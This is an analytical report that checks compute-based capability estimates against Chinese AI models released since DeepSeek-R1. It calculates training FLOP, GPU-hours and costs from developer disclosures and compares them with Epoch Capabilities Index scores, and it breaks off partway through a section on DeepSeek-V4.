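# Efficient Chinese AI models since DeepSeek-R1 as tests of compute-based capability estimates

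## Predicting a model's capability from its training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and the relation is regular enough that outsiders use it to judge models they cannot examine. A compute-based estimate is a prediction of a model's capability from its training compute, sometimes adjusted for its release date. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which came close to the leading American models with far less declared compute. Their release unsettled stock markets and raised doubts about compute-based estimates. DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have each released several more models since then, which can be used to check whether the estimates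 fail again.

A government may have little besides training compute by which to judge a rival's model, because outsiders can't test a model that the rival keeps on its own servers. Compute is harder to hide, since someone has to make and ship the chips, and the buildings that house them use a lot of electricity. A treaty could require its parties to declare the compute of their large training runs, and each party could check the others' declarations against this evidence. Compute figures are also available during a training run, before there is a finished model to test. Some regulatory frameworks already use a fixed threshold of 10^23 operations, according to *Data on AI Models* by Epoch AI, a research institute that catalogues models and the compute used to train them.

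Even if a developer declares its training compute honestly, inferring capability from it requires three assumptions. The first is that two developers with the same compute reach roughly the same capability, or at least that the difference is small and known. The second is that the estimator knows how fast training methods improve, since the same compute produces a better model each year. The third is that the declared run accounts for most of the model's capability, which is doubtful if the developer trained on the outputs of someone else's stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) supports the general idea, arguing that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier and that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage, but it acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

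### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large runs take more than 10^24 FLOP. The notation 3.3e24 means 3.3 × 10^24.

A language model consists of a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. Post-training comes on top of that: fine-tuning on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to good answers. Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute, and there is a simple rule for it:

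C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and then calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3 needs some care because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any given token, and training compute depends on these. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

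6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Somebody who put in the total by mistake would get about 6e25, eighteen times too much.

The other route starts from the hardware. It multiplies the time the chips ran by their peak speed, and then by their utilisation, which is the share of the peak that they reached in practice. DeepSeek declared 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. A calculation in *Artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the H800's peak at 1.4e15 operations per second in FP8, a fast format that stores each number in eight bits, and assumes 40% utilisation. With 2.8 million hours, that comes to:

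2.8e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.4e15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.6e24 FLOP

This estimate is 1.7 times the first one for the same run, probably mainly because the 40% utilisation is a guess. The two estimates agree at 23%. Actual utilisation can be well below 40% when chips wait for data from one another, or when a run does part of its arithmetic in slower, more precise formats. The rule also leaves out post-training, the extra arithmetic that long texts require, and any work repeated after a crash, all of which use GPU-hours.

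For V3, the rule looks like the safer method. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.3e24 FLOP and labels that figure "Confident". A comparison published by the software developer Simon Willison allows a rough cross-check. It lists 30.8 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3 405B and 2.8 million for V3. Dividing Epoch AI's compute figures by those hours gives about 1.2e18 FLOP per GPU-hour for both models. DeepSeek's declared hours and tokens are therefore at least consistent with each other, and they imply no more work per chip than Meta got. This falls short of verification, because a model's published weights show how many parameters it has but give no direct count of the tokens it trained on.

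The "$6 million" that newspapers quoted for V3 is these GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed price of $2 each. At that price, Llama 3 405B would have cost just over $60 million, according to Data Phoenix's *The massive DeepSeek V3 rivals many of the latest openly available models*. The V3 figure covers only the final training run, so it leaves out salaries, chip purchases, and earlier experiments and failed runs.

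### Putting capability on one scale

The estimate also needs a measure of capability. The one that recurs in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI solves for every capability, difficulty and slope at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fit uses no information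 about compute or release dates, so plotting the index against compute is not circular. Using the method's first version, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that each tenfold increase in training compute raises capability by roughly the same amount.

The index is imprecise, so small differences on it mean little. V3's score of 133.1 has an interval from 130.2 to 137.9. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval spans more than six months of progress at the frontier. Scores also change between editions, because Epoch AI refits everything when new results come in. The September 2026 edition still has V3 at 133.1, but with an interval of 128.6 to 135.6. Another Epoch AI edition, which merges the December 2024 release with DeepSeek's improved version of March 2025, has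 it at 136.5. Only scores from the same edition are comparable. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively to benchmarks. Most of the Chinese models discussed here are open-weight, so the index may overstate their capability.

### Where DeepSeek stood in January 2025

The table below uses a single edition of Epoch AI's data, which covers models up to May 2026. It lists the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (405 billion parameters), and several models whose training compute was within a small factor of V3's.

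| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126.0 | 121.5–134.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 3.0e24 | 125.7 | 122.4–129.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 129.1 | 126.5–133.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | December 2024 | 6.9e24 | 127.5 | 124.7–132.6 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 9.3e23 | 131.2 | 128.0–135.8 |
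| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | 133.1 | 130.2–137.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.5e24 | 139.9 | 137.4–145.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 2.3e24 | 131.1 | 127.5–136.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2e24 | 133.1 | 129.7–138.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1e24 | 130.6 | 127.3–135.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored four points higher than Llama 3.1-405B with less than a tenth of the training compute. The intervals overlap, so V3's lead is uncertain, but an estimate from compute alone would have put V3 far behind.

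R1 poses a different problem for the method, because a formula that uses only total training compute would give it nearly the same score as V3. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 by adding reinforcement learning, which trained the model to reason at length before it answers. This added about 6% to the compute and nearly seven points to the score. OpenAI had taken the same step a little earlier with o1, which scores 142.8. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI compares R1's compute, rounded to 4e24, with 4e25 for o1, but calls the o1 number a speculative guess. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training.

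That uncertainty affects most comparisons with closed American models, because their developers rarely publish compute figures. When Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, using data from January 2025, it had no figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some others. It estimated eleven of the missing figures from benchmark scores, reversing the usual method of predicting capability from compute. This is reasonable for drawing a trend in compute, and Epoch AI reports that it barely changed the result. But these estimates can't help show that a Chinese model is more capable than its compute would predict, because they already assume the usual relation between compute and capability. The useful comparisons are therefore mostly with open-weight models, plus GPT-4, whose training compute of 2.1e25 FLOP is an outside estimate that Epoch AI labels "Likely".

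### What it means to beat the estimate

People who say that DeepSeek "beat expectations" can mean several things, and V3 does much better by some of them than by others.

A model passes the undated test if it scores higher than earlier models trained with the same compute. V3 passes easily, scoring seven points higher than Qwen2-72B, which took almost as much compute six months earlier. But nearly any competent new model should pass, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability over time. A pass does show that a fixed table for converting compute into capability is out of date, and a fixed regulatory threshold can go out of date in the same way.

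The dated test allows for that by checking whether the model scores higher than its compute predicts after adjusting for the usual yearly algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by a factor of g^t after t years. V3 was released 653 days, or 1.79 years, after GPT-4. At threefold yearly progress, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 should have taken 2.1e25 / 3^1.79, or about 2.9e24 FLOP. At sixfold progress, it should have taken about 8.5e23 FLOP. Sixfold is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold; threefold is more conservative.

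V3 used 3.3e24 FLOP, which is close to the compute needed to match GPT-4 at threefold progress and almost four times the amount needed at sixfold progress. Because V3 scored seven points higher than GPT-4, testing these rates also requires converting the spare compute into points. The slope that Ho and colleagues measured is roughly nine ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute (after rescaling their units with the two anchor models; their three model families give slopes from about seven to eleven). At threefold progress, V3 had almost no spare compute and should have scored about 126.5, nearly seven points below its actual score. At sixfold progress, it should have scored about 131.5, which is less than two points below its actual score and well inside the margin of error. V3 therefore either clearly exceeded the prediction or roughly met it, depending on a rate of progress that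 nobody knows to within a factor of two.

The choice of starting model also matters, perhaps more. If we start from Llama 3.1-405B, which is only five months older than V3, sixfold annual progress lowers the compute needed to match it to about 1.8e25 FLOP. V3 used less than a fifth of that and scored higher, so it comfortably passes the dated test even at the faster rate. The margin is large because Llama 3.1-405B performed poorly for its compute. It came out sixteen months after GPT-4 and used nearly twice as much compute, but scored only three points higher. Some of the shock of January 2025 probably came from comparing DeepSeek with an inefficient model.

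Comparing a model's score with those of others released at about the same time and trained with about the same compute avoids relying on the yearly rate. V3 scored well above Llama 3.3 70B, which came out in the same month, used twice the compute and scored 127.5. Phi-4, also from December 2024, came within two points of V3 on less than a third of its compute. Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, was two points behind with about 30% less compute than V3. Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model like V3, tied with it in April on two-thirds of the compute, although Meta had over three months more to work with. All of these scores except that of Llama 3.3 70B lie inside V3's interval. V3 was therefore at or near the top among models of similar date and compute, but other developers were getting similar results from similar amounts of compute. Because the comparison requires models whose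 compute is known, it cannot show whether the closed American laboratories were too.

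## Training compute reported for the 2025 releases

When DeepSeek released V3, it published enough for outsiders to calculate its training compute in two ways, from the 6 × N × D rule and from GPU-hours. Chinese developers reported less about the models they released over the rest of 2025. Outsiders can still calculate pre-training compute to within a few percent for most of the open-weight models, if the developer reported the number of tokens truthfully. Post-training compute is much harder to estimate, and DeepSeek, at least, was spending a growing share of its compute on post-training.

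A full account of a model's training compute would include active parameters, training tokens, the type and number of chips, GPU-hours, post-training compute, cost in dollars, and experiments and failed runs. The cost is mainly useful when the developer hasn't disclosed the GPU-hours, since it is usually calculated from them.

### Pre-training compute from parameters and tokens

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 as a family of eight open-weight models. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens in three stages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The first stage used over 30 trillion tokens of general text, the second about 5 trillion with a higher proportion of science, code and reasoning, and the third some hundreds of billions from long documents. The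 rule gives:

6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 45% more than V3. Qwen3 has 40% fewer active parameters than V3, but Alibaba used 2.4 times as many tokens.

Ranking the Qwen3 models by total size gives the wrong order for their training compute. Qwen3-32B is a dense model, so it uses all of its parameters for every token. Alibaba trained it on the same 36 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6.9e24 FLOP, almost 50% more than the flagship's, even though the flagship has seven times as many parameters.

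Zhipu's GLM-4.5, from July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters. Zhipu trained it on 23 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025). Together, these figures give a training compute of 4.4e24 FLOP. The token count appears to include what Zhipu calls mid-training, a series of stages between pre-training and post-training in which the model learned from whole code repositories, long documents, and worked solutions written by another reasoning model.

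Moonshot released Kimi K2 in the same month. It has just over a trillion parameters in total, but only 32.6 billion active ones, which Moonshot usually rounds to 32 billion. With the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot gives in *Kimi K2* (2025), the calculation is:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot's token count is slightly ambiguous. Its two main training phases, of 10 and 5.5 trillion tokens, already add up to the reported 15.5 trillion, but it also describes a closing phase of 400 billion tokens and another of 60 billion with longer texts. These seem to be additional, which would raise the total compute to about 3.1e24 FLOP. Developers also count parameters slightly differently. Zhipu, for instance, leaves out the ones that turn tokens into numbers and back. None of this changes the compute by more than a few percent.

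The pre-training runs of these three flagships therefore used between 3.0e24 and 4.8e24 FLOP, close to V3's 3.3e24 and roughly a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. At the slope of about nine ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that range corresponds to a difference of less than two points, so an estimate from pre-training compute alone would hardly distinguish between the three models.

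All three results rely on token counts reported by the developers. For V3, the declared GPU-hours provided a partial check, but no GPU-hours are known for the pre-training of Qwen3, Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5. Moonshot comes closest to providing such a check for Kimi K2, since it names the chip, the H800, and describes how it divided the work among the chips. Its method could use any multiple of 256 chips, because the number available to a large run often changes during the run. The description does not reveal how many chips Moonshot used.

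The missing GPU-hours can be estimated from the 1.2e18 FLOP per GPU-hour that V3 and Llama 3 405B both reached. At that rate, K2 would have needed about 2.5 million hours, GLM-4.5 about 3.7 million and Qwen3 about 4 million. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, the runs would have cost about $5 million, $7.4 million and $8 million. These estimates give a sense of scale, but they can't confirm the token counts because they were calculated from them.

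If a developer declared half the tokens it had really used to make its model look efficient, the model's predicted score would fall, by the same slope, by slightly under three points, which is less than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. A developer would have to understate its token count several-fold to make an ordinary model look like an exception. The reports contain no sign that any developer did this, but they don't rule it out.

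The method can't give a reliable compute figure for Qwen3-Max because Alibaba has not published the number of active parameters. Alibaba released this larger model in September 2025 through its own servers only. Epoch AI lists it at 1.5e25 FLOP and labels the figure "Speculative", where V3's is "Confident". If Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens as for the rest of the family, 1.5e25 corresponds to about 69 billion active parameters. With 40 billion, the compute would be 8.6e24, and with 100 billion it would be 2.2e25. Qwen3-Max was probably the largest Chinese training run covered in this section, at about three times the compute of Qwen3-235B-A22B, but without a reliable compute figure it is nearly useless for testing how compute and capability relate at a larger scale.

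### What it cost to add reasoning

In 2025, DeepSeek and MiniMax each built on a model they already had and published the cost of only the final stage of training. Their figures therefore look very low next to the cost of training a complete model.

DeepSeek's figure is $294,000 for R1. It appeared in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*, eight months after the model's release. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!* takes the details from the supplement: 198 hours of training for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, each on 512 H800 chips, at $2 per GPU-hour. According to BestHub's *DeepSeek-R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover*, DeepSeek also spent 5,000 GPU-hours on creating examples for fine-tuning.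 The sum works out:

512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours

147,000 × $2 ≈ $294,000

BestHub gives 648 chips instead of 512, but that would raise the cost to about $370,000. The 648 is probably a garbled "64 × 8", which is 512.

The 147,000 GPU-hours are about 5% of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek declared for V3. This fits Epoch AI's compute figures, which put R1 about 6% above V3. More than two thirds of the hours went to R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1's own training run lasted 80 hours and would have cost about $82,000. DeepSeek could have reported only the compute for R1, the model it mainly promoted, but the published figure also covers R1-Zero.

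The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1 does not cover all the work that preceded it. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, quotes DeepSeek's statement that it used A100s to prepare the experiments on a smaller model. The A100 is an older and more restricted Nvidia chip that the company had not previously admitted to owning. The H800 hours already account for the full $294,000, so the A100 hours must be extra, and DeepSeek gave no number for them. Peer review does not settle the total because reviewers can ask DeepSeek about its chip use but cannot measure it.

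MiniMax had published a similar figure three months earlier. Its reasoning model MiniMax-M1 has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and would have cost $534,700 in rent. Three weeks on 512 chips is about 258,000 GPU-hours, which implies a price of $2.07 an hour, so the reported hardware, time and cost are consistent. MiniMax released two versions of M1, one that can think for up to 40,000 tokens and one for up to 80,000. The first is an intermediate stage of the second, so the three weeks presumably cover both.

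MiniMax did not start from nothing, and the earlier steps were much larger. M1 began as MiniMax-Text-01, a model that Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MiniMax-01*, had presented that January. MiniMax first continued its pre-training on another 7.5 trillion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and other material that calls for reasoning. Only then did it fine-tune the model on examples of long reasoning and begin the reinforcement learning. By the rule, the continued pre-training took:

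6 × (45.9 × 10^9) × (7.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

At V3's rate of work per GPU-hour, this would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or $3.4 million, more than six times the advertised sum. The same rate would put the reinforcement learning at 3.1e23 FLOP. The true FLOP count is probably lower, because during reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempted answers, which is slow and leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle.

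The M1 report thus gives enough information to calculate the GPU-hours of the reinforcement learning, an upper limit on its compute, and the compute of the continued pre-training. Calculating M1's total compute also requires the number of tokens used to train MiniMax-Text-01. Each trillion tokens adds 2.8e23 FLOP, so a base model trained on 10 trillion, for example, would bring the total to about 4.8e24 FLOP before reinforcement learning. MiniMax also leaves out two smaller amounts, the compute used for fine-tuning and the number of tokens used to extend the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. It extended the context to a million tokens in four stages, apparently after the 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pre-training.

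The $534,700 figure for M1's reinforcement learning is useful because few developers have published one, but it would be badly misleading as the price of a model comparable to R1. M1's reinforcement learning took about 75% more GPU-hours than all of R1's declared post-training, so there is no sign here that MiniMax had found a much cheaper way to do the same thing. MiniMax does describe two techniques for making reinforcement learning cheaper, and M1 might have cost more without them.

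### DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2

In 2025, DeepSeek continued training V3 rather than pre-training a new model from scratch, releasing V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. The training compute of each new version includes all the compute used to train its predecessors, plus the compute used for the additional training.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives unusually precise figures for the tokens added in training V3.2. DeepSeek started from the last version of V3.1 and changed only the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. In V3.1, every token attends to all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. V3.2 uses sparse attention, in which a small added component selects the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant. DeepSeek first trained this component alone on 2.1 billion tokens, then the whole model on 943.7 billion. It also reports the number of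 training steps and the tokens per step, which multiply to the same totals.

Training 37 billion active parameters on these tokens adds about 2.1e23 FLOP, or 6% of V3's pre-training compute. The rule probably understates this stage's compute, since it ignores the extra arithmetic that long texts require, and DeepSeek trained on sequences of 128,000 tokens. It is also doubtful whether this compute should count towards capability. DeepSeek used it to make the model cheaper to run, and found that an experimental version with sparse attention performed about as well as V3.1. A compute-based estimate would predict a slightly higher score for the additional 6%.

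The V3.2 report doesn't give the number of extra tokens DeepSeek trained V3 on to make V3.1, and states only that DeepSeek extended the context to 128,000 tokens. The omission probably matters little, because each trillion tokens would add 2.2e23 FLOP, or 7% of V3's pre-training compute. V3.1 would have needed several trillion extra tokens for its compute to differ much from V3's.

Post-training matters more. DeepSeek writes that its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. If this refers to the pre-training of V3, it means at least 3.3e23 FLOP, or almost 280,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice what R1 took. Adding up the parts gives V3.2 a minimum of about 3.8e24 FLOP, a sixth more than V3:

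3.3e24 (V3) + 0.2e24 (added tokens) + 0.3e24 (post-training) ≈ 3.8e24 FLOP

"Exceeding 10%" sets no upper limit, though, and DeepSeek does not specify whether it means 10% of the operations, GPU-hours or money. The percentage could differ considerably between these measures, because a GPU-hour of reinforcement learning involves fewer operations than a GPU-hour of pre-training.

DeepSeek explains the increase by arguing that the gap between open models and the leading closed ones had been widening, and it names too little compute in post-training as one of three causes. It also concedes that V3.2 had fewer total training FLOP than its closed competitors. DeepSeek thus attributes its shortcomings partly to a lack of compute, even though its own models had cast doubt on compute as a guide to capability.

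### The $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking

In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length and can use tools as it reasons. Many articles reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train. The figure comes from a CNBC article, quoted by Willison, that attributed it to "a source familiar with the matter". CNBC could not independently verify the costs it reported, according to a copy of the article on the blog survival8 (2025).

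Other reports soon repeated the number without the caveats. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* credits CNBC for it without mentioning the unnamed source, and adds that it is $1 million less than the cost DeepSeek had reported for V3. KMJournal makes the same comparison. Both are comparing an anonymous source's figure with one that DeepSeek had published itself, along with the GPU-hours it was based on.

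Moonshot has never confirmed the reported training cost of USD4.6 million. According to The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025), the company did not comment on the cost. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, reports that when users asked about the figure in a Reddit question-and-answer session, the chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that it "is not an official number". Yang added that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it. Zhang's (2025) version of his answer also mentions failed experiments. Yang did not say the number was wrong or offer another. KMJournal reports that a Moonshot representative described the training as much cheaper than that of American companies and named the chips as H800s, which tells us little about the amount.

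At $2 per GPU-hour, the $4.6 million attributed to K2 Thinking would pay for 2.3 million GPU-hours, or about 2.8e24 FLOP at V3's training throughput. K2's pre-training alone took 3.0e24 FLOP. If the $4.6 million covered the whole model, it would not quite have paid for K2, with nothing left for the additional training that produced K2 Thinking. If it covered only the additional training, Moonshot would have spent almost as much on that as on K2, and the total would be near 5.8e24 FLOP. The figure fits best as a rough cost of K2's pre-training that somebody later attached to K2 Thinking, though this is a guess. On any reading, it is a poor basis for estimating K2 Thinking's compute.

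Epoch AI lists K2 Thinking at 4.2e24 FLOP, 1.2e24 more than the rule gives for K2. The K2 figure counts only pre-training, while the K2 Thinking figure presumably also includes an allowance for everything Moonshot did afterwards. The 460 billion tokens at the end of K2's pre-training can explain less than a tenth of the difference, so nearly all of it must be an allowance for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot says it used more FLOP for reinforcement learning than it did with its earlier model K1.5, but it does not give either amount.

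The allowance is large, at about 40% of K2's pre-training compute. R1's post-training took about 5% of V3's hours, and V3.2's took over 10%. The allowance could still be right, since developers were increasing their reinforcement learning quickly in 2025 and K2 Thinking appeared ten months after R1. But more than a quarter of the compute listed for K2 Thinking is an outsider's estimate rather than a figure Moonshot declared.

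The usual slope predicts a difference of only about 1.3 ECI points between 3.0e24 and 4.2e24, but it is a poor guide to the effect of post-training. For the step from V3 to R1, it would have predicted a gain of about a quarter of a point, while the actual gain was nearly seven. The developers disclose the least about post-training compute, which has recently had the largest effect for its size. Even if they published it, an estimator would need to treat it separately from pre-training compute instead of adding the two together.

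### Experiments, specialists and generated text

None of the reports gives the total compute used for experiments, although several describe experiments at length. Moonshot's is the most specific. The company trained small models with between 1.2e20 and 9e20 FLOP each to decide on one detail of K2's design. The largest used 0.03% as much compute as K2's pre-training, so it would take hundreds of such runs to make a noticeable difference. Moonshot also tested its training method on a much larger model, with 9 billion active parameters, and ran into an instability that it had to solve before it could train K2. Moonshot does not say how many tokens it used for that run, but each trillion would have taken about 5e22 FLOP, or just under 2% of K2's pre-training compute.

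Moonshot also reports that K2's pre-training had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's errors that can force a developer to repeat part of a run. This is some evidence that K2's final run contained little repeated work. There is no comparable information for the other models.

MiniMax describes several problems in training M1 but doesn't quantify them. The model's scores initially failed to rise during reinforcement learning, which MiniMax traced to small differences in numerical precision between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model. Unsuitable settings for the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, could also stop the training from converging. Later, as MiniMax lengthened the model's reasoning, the ends of its answers degenerated into garbled text. Each of these problems must have used some computing time. MiniMax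 describes the three weeks as the time for a full run, so the $534,700 most likely covers only the attempt that worked.

Some of the other missing compute is harder to classify because it went into models that were neither experiments nor the released product. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and several kinds of tool use, then trained the final model on examples they generated. Zhipu did much the same for GLM-4.5 with three expert models, for reasoning, tool use and general conversation. The released models owe part of their ability to these specialists, so it would be reasonable to count the specialists' compute as part of the final training run. DeepSeek's "exceeding 10%" probably includes its specialists, since it describes the post-training budget as a whole, but DeepSeek does not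 state this explicitly. Zhipu reported no such figure for GLM-4.5.

V3 also has this problem, so it is a less tidy starting point than it first appears. In a passage that Willison quotes, DeepSeek explains that it distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series of models into V3 during post-training. V3 had therefore already learned from an R1-type model, even though it was released before R1 and served as R1's base. The $5.6 million for V3 covers only V3's own run and excludes the compute for that teacher model. As far as anyone can tell, the $294,000 for R1 excludes it too.

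Qwen3's training data raise the same issue on a larger scale. Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, instructions, code and other material. At two operations per parameter per token, generating each trillion tokens with the 72-billion-parameter version would have taken about 1.4e23 FLOP, or 3% of Qwen3's pre-training compute. A few trillion tokens would have taken perhaps a tenth as much compute as pre-training, or less if smaller models generated most of them.

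The table shows the checklist for each release. A dash means that the reports and articles named above give no figure. The figures in the last column come from applying the rule to the developers' inputs, except those attributed to Epoch AI.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Chips | GPU-hours | Post-training compute | Stated cost | Experiments and failed runs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
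| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | V3's 14.8 trillion | 512 H800 | 147,000, besides V3's 2.788 million | 147,000 GPU-hours | $294,000, without V3 | A100 trials, no hours | 3.5e24 (Epoch AI) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | — | — | — | — | Described, no total | 4.8e24, pre-training only |
| MiniMax-M1 | 45.9 billion | 7.5 trillion on top of MiniMax-Text-01 | 512 H800 for reinforcement learning | About 258,000 for reinforcement learning | As GPU-hours | $534,700 for reinforcement learning | Failures described, no hours | 2.1e24 for continued pre-training; total unknown |
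| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion, probably plus 0.46 trillion | H800, number not given | — | — | — | Small trials of up to 9e20 FLOP; no total | 3.0e24 to 3.1e24, pre-training only |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | — | — | — | — | Described, no total | 4.4e24, without post-training |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37 billion | V3's 14.8 trillion plus an unstated addition | — | — | — | — | — | More than 3.3e24 |
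| Qwen3-Max | — | — | — | — | — | — | — | 1.5e25 (Epoch AI, speculative) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32.6 billion | As Kimi K2 | H800, number not given | — | — | $4.6 million, from an unnamed source; not confirmed | Mentioned by Yang, no figure | 4.2e24 (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | V3.1's plus 0.95 trillion | — | — | More than 10% of pre-training cost | — | Described, no total | At least 3.8e24 |

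## Training compute reported for the 2026 releases

DeepSeek still published active parameter and token counts for its 2026 models, so outsiders can calculate their pre-training compute with the 6 × N × D rule. For V4, though, it left out the GPU-hours and cost that had provided a second estimate for V3. The compute for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to estimate, because its active parameters are known but its token count apparently isn't. The available figures show that the largest Chinese runs have grown. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, and K3 probably took at least as much as V4-Pro.

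### DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 as two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. DeepSeek pre-trained them on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The rule gives:

V4-Pro: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

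V4-Flash therefore used about a quarter less compute than V3. If ECI rises nine points per tenfold increase in compute, V4-Pro should score about five points higher than V4-Flash. The two V4 models are a better test of this slope than the 2025 flagships because they are further apart in compute, come from one developer and share most of their data and methods.

DeepSeek describes the two runs in detail, including the learning rates and the number of experts in each layer. But the paper's chapters on infrastructure and pre-training give no chip count, GPU-hours or cost, and The Economist has pointed out that the paper lacks a training-cost estimate like the one DeepSeek gave for V3. At V3's rate of computation per GPU-hour, V4-Pro would have needed about 8 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour, and V4-Flash about 2 million, or $4 million. These conversions are less certain than the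 ones for the 2025 models, because V4 may have run on different chips and its new architecture may use them more or less efficiently.

The token counts are also harder to check than those for V3.2, for which DeepSeek reported both the number of training steps and the tokens per step. For V4-Pro, it reported a maximum of 94.4 million tokens per step but not the total number of steps.

The rule doesn't count repeated work, and V4's training included some. DeepSeek reports "notable instability challenges", including loss spikes, which it traced to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. The router, which chooses the experts for each token, seemed to make these values worse. When a spike occurred, an automatic procedure went back a short way in the run and continued for a while with experts chosen by a slightly older version of the network. This added about 20% to the running time while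 it was active. DeepSeek calls the overall overhead negligible, which is plausible if spikes were rare, but it doesn't say how often they happened.

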